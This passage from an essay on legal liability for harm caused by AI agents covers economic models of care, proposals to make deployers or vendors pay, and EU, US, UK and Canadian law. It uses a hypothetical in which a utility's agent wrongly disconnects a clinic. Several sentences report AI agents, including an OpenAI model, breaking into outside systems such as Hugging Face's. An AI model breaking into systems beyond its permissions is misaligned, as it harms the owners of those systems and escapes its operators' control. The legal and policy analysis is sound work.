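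This reasoning depends on what courts can verify, which may change. *Position*, a 2024 paper on agents and liability by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, argues that existing research can identify reasonable steps for developers to take against foreseeable harms. If courts could check those steps reliably, the case for leaving the remaining loss with the vendor would be weaker.

### What the example assumes

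This analysis assumes that both parties know the probabilities and costs, can pay what they owe, and care only about the average cost. It also assumes that the court makes no mistakes and costs nothing to run. But Shavell cites estimates suggesting that running the legal system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Courts also make mistakes, and a party that isn't sure what the standard requires may spend too much on precautions.

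The court also has to choose the right standard of care. Shavell notes that the best level of care for one party generally depends on what the other can do and at what cost. So to decide whether the utility needed a blocking program, a court has to know roughly how much the vendor's testing could achieve, though it doesn't have to establish whether the vendor did that testing.

A more serious problem is that the example holds constant how much the utility uses the agent. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished the care people take from how much of a risky activity they undertake. A utility that has met the standard bears none of the remaining loss, so it has little reason to consider whether the agent should handle 100,000 accounts instead of 10,000. None of the usual liability rules gives both parties the right incentives for both care and amount of activity.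 The vendor could partly correct the utility's incentive by charging for each account the agent handles and including the expected harm in the price.

### Caps, insolvency and missing evidence

Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability. Suppose the rule that works is in force, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at $100,000 and the utility has to pay the clinic the rest. Testing now cuts the vendor's expected payment from $5,000 to $2,000. Because testing costs $20,000 and saves the vendor only $3,000, the vendor stops testing. The utility keeps its program, because without the program it would bear the whole loss.

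| | Vendor's expected cost | Utility's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 cap | $5,000 | $55,000 | $60,000 |

The cap makes the vendor $35,000 better off and the utility $45,000 worse off. The cap would have to be about $667,000, two thirds of the harm, before testing saved the vendor money again. A vendor with a lower cap might still test to protect its reputation or to satisfy a regulator, but not because of what it might owe this customer.

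Limited assets weaken the incentive to test, just as a liability cap does. An integrator with $100,000 can't lose more than that, whatever the law says. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. It can be worse than a cap, because the utility may not know how little the integrator owns, and a clinic that can claim only against the integrator goes unpaid. Shavell lists several responses, including minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation, and liability for a party that has some control over the one that cannot pay. In an AI supply chain, that last response could mean making a model developer liable for harm caused by a small integrator that it has allowed to sell agents for critical work.

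Missing evidence weakens the vendor's incentive to test, as a cap does. If the utility could prove that the vendor's product caused the harm only half the time, the vendor would expect to pay half as much. Its saving from testing would fall to $15,000, and it would stop testing. The break-even point is again two thirds, here the chance of proving causation. Shavell's remedy for injurers who escape liability in this way is to raise the damages. If a claimant succeeds with probability *q*, damages of 1/*q* times the harm restore the incentive, so a vendor that escapes liability half the time should pay double when it is held liable.

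### When bargaining could repair a bad rule

A vendor and a utility that knew all these figures would not accept the $100,000 cap. The utility could offer $40,000 a year to remove it, and each side would end up $5,000 better off. This is an instance of the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain without cost will reach the cheapest arrangement whatever the legal rule. Shavell similarly argues that customers who know exactly how risky a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, so the manufacturer has a reason to make it safe even without liability.

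Deployers rarely know this much. A utility with black-box access can't tell a 10% risk from a 4% risk, so it doesn't know what the vendor's testing is worth or whether the vendor has done it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that bargaining will solve the problem, partly because experiments have not supported the theorem very well and partly because a developer can't fully inform its customers if it can't fully predict its own system.

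Bargaining faces two further obstacles. First, a developer's testing benefits all of its customers, so each has a reason to let another pay for it. Second, the clinic takes no part in the negotiations. If the law let them, the vendor and the utility could both gain from a contract that left the loss with the clinic. Bargaining can improve matters only after the law has made at least one of them pay for the clinic's loss.

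### Making the deployer pay

The simplest proposal is that the deployer should pay for all the harm its agent causes, because it chose to use the agent. A deployer that knows it will pay will ask hard questions before buying, and vendors will have to answer them to make a sale. Herbosch accepts part of this argument for harm that deployers suffer themselves, since bearing that loss encourages them to rely on an agent only as far as is sensible. But the argument works only if the deployer can understand the vendor's answers.

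*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) tests a similar idea in a formal model. A 2024 US rule forbids healthcare providers that receive federal funds from using clinical algorithms in ways that discriminate, which puts the legal risk on the software's user. In the model, a firm decides how accurate to make an AI tool for two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A physician then decides whether to consult the tool. The physician pays a penalty for following a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient if the tool is less accurate for that group.

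A small penalty makes the physician consult the tool less often for disadvantaged patients, so a rule meant to protect them reduces their access to the tool. As the penalty rises, the vendor spends more on accuracy for that group and eventually makes the tool equally accurate for both groups, and the physician uses it more again. Penalizing the user can therefore lead the vendor to improve the tool, but only if the penalty is large, and a smaller one may leave patients worse off.

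The physician in the model knows how accurate the tool is for each group. Most deployers know nothing this precise about their agents, which probably makes the outcome worse. A utility that distrusts its agent in general can cancel the contract, but the vendor learns little from that about what to fix.

### Making the vendor pay

The opposite proposal puts the loss on the firm that knows the system and can change it. Anat Lior, a legal scholar at Drexel University, told Axios that leading AI developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Lior doesn't think black-box systems make this impractical. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data.

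If the vendor paid for every loss, the utility in the example would drop its blocking program and give the agent whatever access was convenient. Lior avoids this by making the companies that host and deploy models bear a share of the loss when their choices contribute to the harm. This is close to the rule that worked, as long as courts can check those choices. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites legal scholar Miriam Buiten's similar argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. The reason is sound, but it doesn't mean each should pay a fixed half.

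Vendor liability may also discourage useful products. Herbosch points out that vendors don't collect all the benefits of their systems. Safer cars, for instance, also benefit cyclists, who pay the manufacturer nothing. A vendor that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may build too little. Herbosch would cover the difference with insurance schemes or public subsidies, which seems better than leaving victims to bear the losses. *Governing AI Agents* warns that a stricter standard for specialized agents could deter well-resourced developers from building them. That might leave the work to small integrators, which are more likely to be insolvent when a victim files a claim.

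Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove that the maker was careless, which is especially hard for an outsider to do.

### Making liability follow control

A third approach assigns responsibility according to who controlled the part of the system that went wrong. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides an AI system into five layers, each involving deliberate human choices: the goal the developer sets, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and supervision afterwards. Hilbert would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and what it should have foreseen. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not the roll. Similarly, a model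 developer is responsible for the range of behavior it created, even though it never chose any particular sentence or command.

In the clinic's case, the developer would be responsible for how often the model misreads accounts, the integrator for any instruction to reduce unpaid bills regardless of the consequences, and the utility for letting the agent issue orders without limits. If a court could not separate their contributions, the clinic could recover the whole sum from any one of them.

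Dividing losses by comparative fault differs from a fixed split because each party's share depends on what it did wrong. Shavell shows that this can lead both sides to take proper care, since a party that is careless while the other is careful pays for the whole loss. But it works only if the court can see how careful each party was. To address this, Hilbert proposes a presumption of defect. When a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, its maker would have to prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. Under such a presumption, a vendor pays if it cannot prove that it took care, which brings the approach much closer to the rule in the example.

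The outcome may depend, though, on how broadly a judge describes the harm when deciding whether it was foreseeable. Anyone could foresee that a disconnection agent would sometimes disconnect the wrong customer, but hardly anyone could have predicted the particular error that put this clinic on the list.

### Making whoever runs the model pay

After OpenAI announced that one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, the online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposed a simpler rule. A company that runs a model would be responsible for the model's actions as if the company had taken them itself, whether or not it was careless. Anthropic would be responsible for Claude when running it on Google's hardware, and Google would be responsible for Kimi, a Chinese model, when running it on its own hardware.

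The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. But it makes who pays depend on where the model runs, even though moving the model to another server wouldn't change who could have prevented the harm. If the utility's agent uses a closed model on the developer's service, the developer pays, even if the utility gave the agent reckless permissions. If the utility runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the utility pays, even for a flaw that came from training. The post argues that regulation works best when the single party most capable of preventing harm bears full responsibility. This is close to Calabresi's test, and it fails in the same way when both parties should take care.

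The post proposes extending the rule to criminal liability, and most of the objections in the comments are to this part. One commenter says that when a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat the owner as having bitten anyone. Another predicts that individuals would set up a limited liability company just to run the model, which brings back the problem of insolvency.

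### Whether liability discourages testing

All these proposals assume that a firm facing liability will look for dangers and remove them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that fear of liability can instead discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their most advanced models. This matters because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. If a claimant has to prove carelessness, the most damaging evidence may be the vendor's own report showing that it knew about the fault, and a vendor can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test.

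A commenter on the no-fault post replied that the problem comes from negligence law. If the vendor pays whether or not it was careless, a test report can't turn an innocent vendor into a liable one, and finding the fault early saves money. This is a good answer about testing but a weaker one about disclosure, because a claimant still has to prove that the agent caused the harm, and a vendor may prefer to withhold a report that would help prove it.

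Herbosch's scheme gives vendors a reason to disclose, because the deployer's duty of care rises with what the vendor has told it. A clear warning therefore moves some of the responsibility to the deployer. Vendors may respond by warning about everything. A utility that receives 300 pages of possible failures is hardly better informed than one that receives none, so courts would need to count only warnings that the deployer could act on.

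Ramakrishnan does not think any change to liability rules, by courts or legislatures, can adequately solve the problem. The article still defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers, and would let a claimant reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behavior clearly defies legitimate expectations of safety. But it also calls for regulation before release, in which government bodies or neutral experts make sure developers are investigating properly. The view that liability is not enough seems right about disclosure, because liability can give a vendor a reason to learn about a danger without giving it a reason to tell anyone else.

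### Safety rules for one firm or both

Regulation before release raises the question of which firm to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a "domain specialist", roughly an integrator. The developer chooses a level of safety, and the integrator can then raise it. Each pays for its own contribution, at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. In the model, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

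If both firms have the same costs and split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results, in arbitrary units:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the integrator only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

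Without regulation, each firm contributes half of the safety. If the integrator must meet a minimum of 0.49, which the product already exceeds, the developer stops investing because it knows the integrator has to reach 0.49 by itself. The integrator then does all the safety work and loses almost all its profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the firms divide the revenue, provided each gets some. A minimum at or above the unregulated safety level can't have this effect.

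Setting suitable minimum safety levels for both firms works much better. Each firm would have liked to promise more safety in return for the same promise from the other, but neither could trust the other to keep it. Regulation makes the promises binding, and both firms earn more (last row of the table).

The model covers safety standards, not liability, and assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is doubtful when they can't tell how safe it is. Still, if the law requires only the utility to add safeguards, the vendor may decide that it no longer needs its own.

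### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Economic models assign losses to a blameless party if doing so reduces future harm. Under the rule in the worked example, the vendor pays in the 2% of years when something goes wrong despite both parties' care, though neither is at fault. By Thompson's criteria, blame also requires knowledge and control. A utility that could not have known about a flaw in the model's training is not to blame for it, but may still be to blame for giving control of people's electricity to an agent it could not check.

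The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen when people ignore this distinction. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, according to Elish, the nearest human operator, who often had little control, may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the firms behind it. At the utility, this could be a clerk who approves disconnection orders all day at a few seconds each, and whose name is in the log next to the order that cut off the clinic's power.

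Preventing jurors from assigning fault to the AI system may have a similar effect. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to an AI system, and how they reassign it when they cannot. In one illustration, the deployer has 40% of the fault, the user 35%, the AI system 15% and the victim 10%. If the deployer absorbed all of the AI system's share, it would have 55%. The study calls any part that goes to someone else "blame leakage". In a claim for $1,000,000, moving all 15% to the victim would cut the victim's compensation from $900,000 to $750,000.

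The choice of checkable standard therefore affects how well mistakes are caught, as well as the utility's budget. If the standard is that staff must approve every order, the utility can meet it cheaply by giving one clerk thousands of orders to approve. The record will look perfect, and the clerk will be the obvious person to blame. If the standard is the blocking program, a court can check compliance just as easily, and catching a mistake doesn't depend on a tired person noticing one clinic in a long list.

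## European law on vendors and deployers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out the precautions that vendors and deployers of AI must take. Regulators can fine firms that break it, but it gives victims no right to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive governs the compensation firms owe when a product injures someone, and it treats software that reaches the market after 8 December 2026 like any other product. Neither law gives an ordinary deployer the right to inspect a vendor's model.

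### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

Under the AI Act, a provider is a firm that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its professional work. If the clinic were in the EU, the integrator would be the provider of the disconnection agent, the model developer the provider of the underlying model, and the utility the deployer.

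Most of the duties that would help the utility apply only to high-risk systems. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of electricity. It isn't obvious that a disconnection agent is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes systems that serve only efficiency, automation or convenience, and the integrator would describe its agent that way. But the exclusion doesn't apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and cutting off a clinic's power can do that. The case for calling the agent high-risk seems stronger, though no court will have to decide until the rules apply. If the integrator showed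 that its agent was not high-risk, the utility would get only the information its contract promised.

Dividing the work among several agents would probably not keep a system from being classified as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

### Instructions from the vendor, duties for the deployer

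The integrator of a high-risk system has to supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists what they must contain:

- the system's purpose and the accuracy that the provider measured in testing
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put people at risk
- measures for human oversight
- changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
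- maintenance, including software updates, and the way to collect and read the logs

This would help a utility that can't test the agent itself. But the integrator doesn't have to share individual test results, and it can warn only about weaknesses that it knows of or could foresee. The instructions won't include a fault that the model developer hasn't disclosed to the integrator.

In return, the utility takes on the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions, monitor the agent, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. The people overseeing the agent must have the competence, training, authority and support they need. A clerk who approves disconnection orders all day would hardly meet that description, so the utility should find it difficult to cite the clerk's approvals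 as proof of care.

If the utility has reason to think that the agent may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the agent and tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks product safety). After a serious incident, it must inform the integrator immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The duty to stop suits a deployer with black-box access fairly well, because the deployer can comply without knowing why the agent failed.

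Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell individuals when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. A household facing disconnection would receive this notice, but the clinic would not, because the duty covers only natural persons, not organizations.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can become a provider, even unintentionally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the utility had bought a general office agent and later assigned it to disconnections, and that use was high-risk, it would take on a provider's duties. These include technical documentation and a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An organization with no machine-learning staff could hardly meet these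 duties alone.

The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since the Digital Omnibus, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. These are what a deployer would most want, but a deployer is entitled to them under the Act only once it has taken on a provider's responsibilities.

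Even then, the vendor does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors of general-purpose agents have a strong incentive to include this ban in their terms. A utility that overlooked it would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the vendor's assistance. Checking the vendor's list of forbidden uses before giving an agent a new job is probably the easiest precaution a deployer can take under the Act.

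### What suppliers owe the integrator

The integrator needs information from its own suppliers too. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty, and of the original vendor's duty to cooperate, punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

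Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models whether or not anyone puts their models to a high-risk use. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the developer must give firms that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties. Some open-source models are exempt. A firm that fine-tunes a model does not automatically take on the developer's duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The documentation goes to the integrator, and Article 53 does not entitle the utility to see it.

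The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers' documentation (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
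| High-risk AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 13, 25 and 26 take effect on the dates set for high-risk systems, so the utility has none of these rights or duties yet. It may have to wait past those dates. An integrator that lawfully sells the first copy of an agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

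Few agents keep the same design for long, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. In June 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on duties along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies.

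### Where information fails to flow

In another CERRE paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) asks whether the information due under Article 25(4) can reach the firm that needs it. The paper starts with a fairly simple chain, in which Microsoft's Copilot runs on OpenAI's GPT models. A firm that built a high-risk product on Copilot would deal with Microsoft but perhaps never with OpenAI. Article 25(4) appears to require a separate agreement with each supplier, but a firm can't make one with a supplier it doesn't deal with or can't identify.

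Agents make the chain longer and less stable. Schnurr describes an AI financial adviser that combines agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each of which may run on a different model. Together, the agents can behave in ways that none of the models does alone, so the documentation for each model may not cover the risks of the whole system. Agents also call outside services while they work, most often search engines. The search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its results, and the integrator is unlikely to get a written agreement from it. Schnurr leaves open whether such services are exempt, since most are free to use but not open-source.

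This could easily matter to the clinic. If the disconnection agent looked up the clinic's address on an online map that showed a private house there, the map may have caused the mistake. The integrator would have no agreement entitling it to ask the map's operator what happened.

Schnurr proposes that information pass from firm to firm along existing contracts. Article 25(4) would bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of and accepted such a use. This is more practical than asking an integrator to find and sign up every supplier, and it would spare a search engine's operator from answering thousands of questionnaires. But a model developer two steps away would owe information only if every contract in between required it. Schnurr asks for guidance on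 these earlier steps, conceding that Article 25(4) largely leaves them out. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared. They have an obvious interest in narrow duties for suppliers, although the views are Schnurr's own.

An integrator can't request details of an update it doesn't know about, so the supplier has to volunteer them. The integrator must keep whatever logs it controls, but if it reaches the model through an API, the logs of what the model did usually stay with the supplier. The integrator must also report and investigate serious incidents, but its suppliers have to help only as far as Article 25(4) and the agreement under it require. Schnurr warns that voluntary cooperation may fail once an incident has occurred and the firms involved start thinking about lawsuits.

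### Who is liable for a defective agent

In a lawsuit, a court can order a vendor to disclose evidence it would not share voluntarily. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that still applies to products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. The directive covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

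The integrator is liable as the manufacturer of the agent. The model developer is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the agent defective. If either firm is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or authorized representative in the EU. A seller that puts its own brand on another firm's agent counts as the manufacturer.

An ordinary deployer is not liable under the directive. But a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A utility that rebuilds its vendor's agent could therefore become both a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the directive.

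Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people can rightly expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, the effect of products connected to it, and any ability to keep learning after release. This definition suits agents reasonably well, because a court can judge what an agent did without understanding how the model works. But it doesn't settle how reliable an agent has to be. An agent that makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 actions may still be safer than the clerks it replaced, and the directive sets no error rate or standard of comparison.

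### Evidence and presumptions

A patient injured during the power cut would struggle to prove a defect without help, because the records that might explain the mistake belong to the integrator and the model developer. Article 9 addresses this by requiring that courts be able to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order cannot go beyond what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters because few victims could interpret a model's weights.

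Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the victim would otherwise have to prove.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
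| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but they still change its incentives. Without them, a vendor that nobody else can inspect does better in court by revealing less. In the earlier worked example, a vendor stopped testing once victims could prove causation only half the time. Under Article 10, a vendor that withholds its test records must persuade the court that its product was not defective.

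A vendor that never ran the tests has no records to disclose. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove applies here if the victim can show that a defect is likely. A result like the utility's four wrong disconnections in a hundred reruns would probably be enough.

But the patient would need the utility's help to use that result. Article 9 applies to the defendant, and the utility, as an ordinary deployer, is not a defendant under the directive. To get the utility's logs, the patient would have to rely on national evidence rules or sue the utility separately under national law. The logs may also be gone by then, because a victim has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the firm responsible, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

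The delay to the AI Act also weakens the second presumption in the table. Courts will probably treat the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as mandatory safety rules. But the requirements for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, so for almost all of the directive's first year, victims won't be able to use a breach of them to establish a defect.

### Defenses and recourse

Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive keeps this defense except for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A developer that updates its model every few weeks therefore can't escape liability for a defect caused by an update by showing that the model was safe when sold.

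Vendors are more likely to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This test is objective, so a vendor can't rely on its own failure to look. In Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective, every team that had the weights and training data found the objective, and a court might reasonably expect developers to use the same access. But the defense could well succeed for a failure that occurs once in a million actions. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defense, and may introduce new exclusions for particular categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest.

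The model developer has an additional defense if the defect was due to the integrator's design or instructions. If both firms are liable, Article 12 allows the patient to recover the whole amount from either, without waiting for them to resolve a dispute that may last years. Article 14 lets the firm that paid pursue the other under national law. However, an integrator can't pursue a small software supplier if it agreed in their contract not to.

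Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude what a vendor owes the injured person. A liability cap in the integrator's contract with the utility would therefore not affect the patient's claim, though it could limit how much the utility recovers for itself.

Carelessness by the utility doesn't reduce the patient's compensation either. If the utility had let the agent issue orders without limit, the integrator would still owe the patient the full amount under Article 13, and national law would decide whether the integrator could recover some of it from the utility. If it could, the result would be close to the rule that worked in the earlier example, where the vendor bears the loss unless the deployer skipped a precaution that a court can check. If it couldn't, the directive would give the utility little reason to restrict the agent.

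### What the clinic could recover

The clinic could not claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can claim only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used exclusively for work. It covers financial losses only when they result from one of these kinds of harm.

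Assuming a defect in the agent caused the disconnection, the losses would divide as follows.

| Loss | Can the person or organization claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury when equipment stops | Yes |
| Spoiled food in a household that the agent also cut off | Yes, as damage to private property |
| The clinic's spoiled vaccines | No, because the clinic is an organization and used them only for work |
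| The clinic's lost income | No |
| Compensation that the utility pays to the clinic | No |

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the new rules drop the old €500 deductible for property damage, so small private losses are recoverable in full. The directive does not cover business losses, even large ones, so PocketOS would have had no claim for its deleted database, which it used professionally. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells a financial agent under its own brand is likewise liable for harm to people but not for the money the agent loses. ActuIA gives JPMorgan as an example of a bank whose clients bear the losses its AI agent makes.

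Electricity is also a product under the directive, but an injured patient would probably struggle to sue the utility as its manufacturer. The complaint would be that no electricity arrived, and it would be hard to call missing electricity defective.

To recover its own losses, the clinic has to rely on its supply contract with the utility or on national negligence law. The utility can then rely on its contract with the integrator. If the clinic has compensated an injured patient, it may be able to take over the patient's claim against the vendors, where national law or a contract allows. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the Act would help mainly with evidence. The clinic could use logs and incident reports to show what the utility knew, and a national court might treat a breach of Article 26 as evidence of negligence.

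Even the patient's claim depends on where in the EU the clinic is. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and not all will be on time. Austria closed its consultation on a draft on 12 November, but according to Januschewsky, the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a national law exists, a private person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, because directives are addressed to governments. A patient injured in Austria in January might have to rely on the older product liability law, under which it is less clear that software is a product.

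### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would also have helped the clinic. It would have covered claims based on carelessness, whether brought by businesses or individuals. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

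The question came up again after AI agents from several developers broke into outside systems in 2026. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took opposite sides. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be reversed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay, and called for a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

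Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right group who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, had said at a summit in Dublin the week before that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But in an interview for Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, listed the German center-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

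Kokalari reasonably argues that adding rules before the existing ones apply makes it hard to know what is missing. But the AI Act cannot replace liability law, because its fines go to public funds and would not cover the clinic's losses. The charger comparison also has a weakness, because a person hurt by a defective AI product will soon have much the same rights as one hurt by a charger, once national laws are in place. Businesses will not have those rights, and the 2022 proposal would not have given them such rights either, because they would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

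The break-in at Hugging Face shows where the law protects victims least. Hugging Face can't claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. Even an individual's claim might fail if the agents were still in testing, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework might help victims of similar attacks, but it would not help a clinic that lost its electricity because an agent misread a bill.

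## Courts and statutes in the United States, Britain, Canada and India

In these four countries, someone harmed by an AI agent has a clearer claim against the deployer than against the vendor. Courts and regulators apply ordinary consumer, contract and negligence law to organizations that use AI, and have given little weight to the argument that the software acted by itself. The law on claims against vendors is much less settled. The best-known case, against the software firm Workday, is in its fourth year without a trial, and the US Congress has not passed any of the bills that would make AI developers liable.

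### The deployer answers for its agent

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out claiming the discount after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

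To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the answer accurate, and that Moffatt had relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

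Moffatt needed only a screenshot of the chatbot's wrong answer and did not have to explain why the chatbot gave it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision does not bind other courts and concerned a few hundred dollars, but its reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot that the airline had bought from a vendor.

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says expressly that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplies the agent. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't check that its supplier has trained the agent to comply. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate consumers. The CMA recommends testing the agent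 before release, regularly reviewing its decisions, and correcting problems quickly. A deployer with black-box access can do most of this, but will usually have to take the supplier's word about the training. The guidance concerns consumers, so it would help a household that the utility wrongly disconnected but probably not the clinic.

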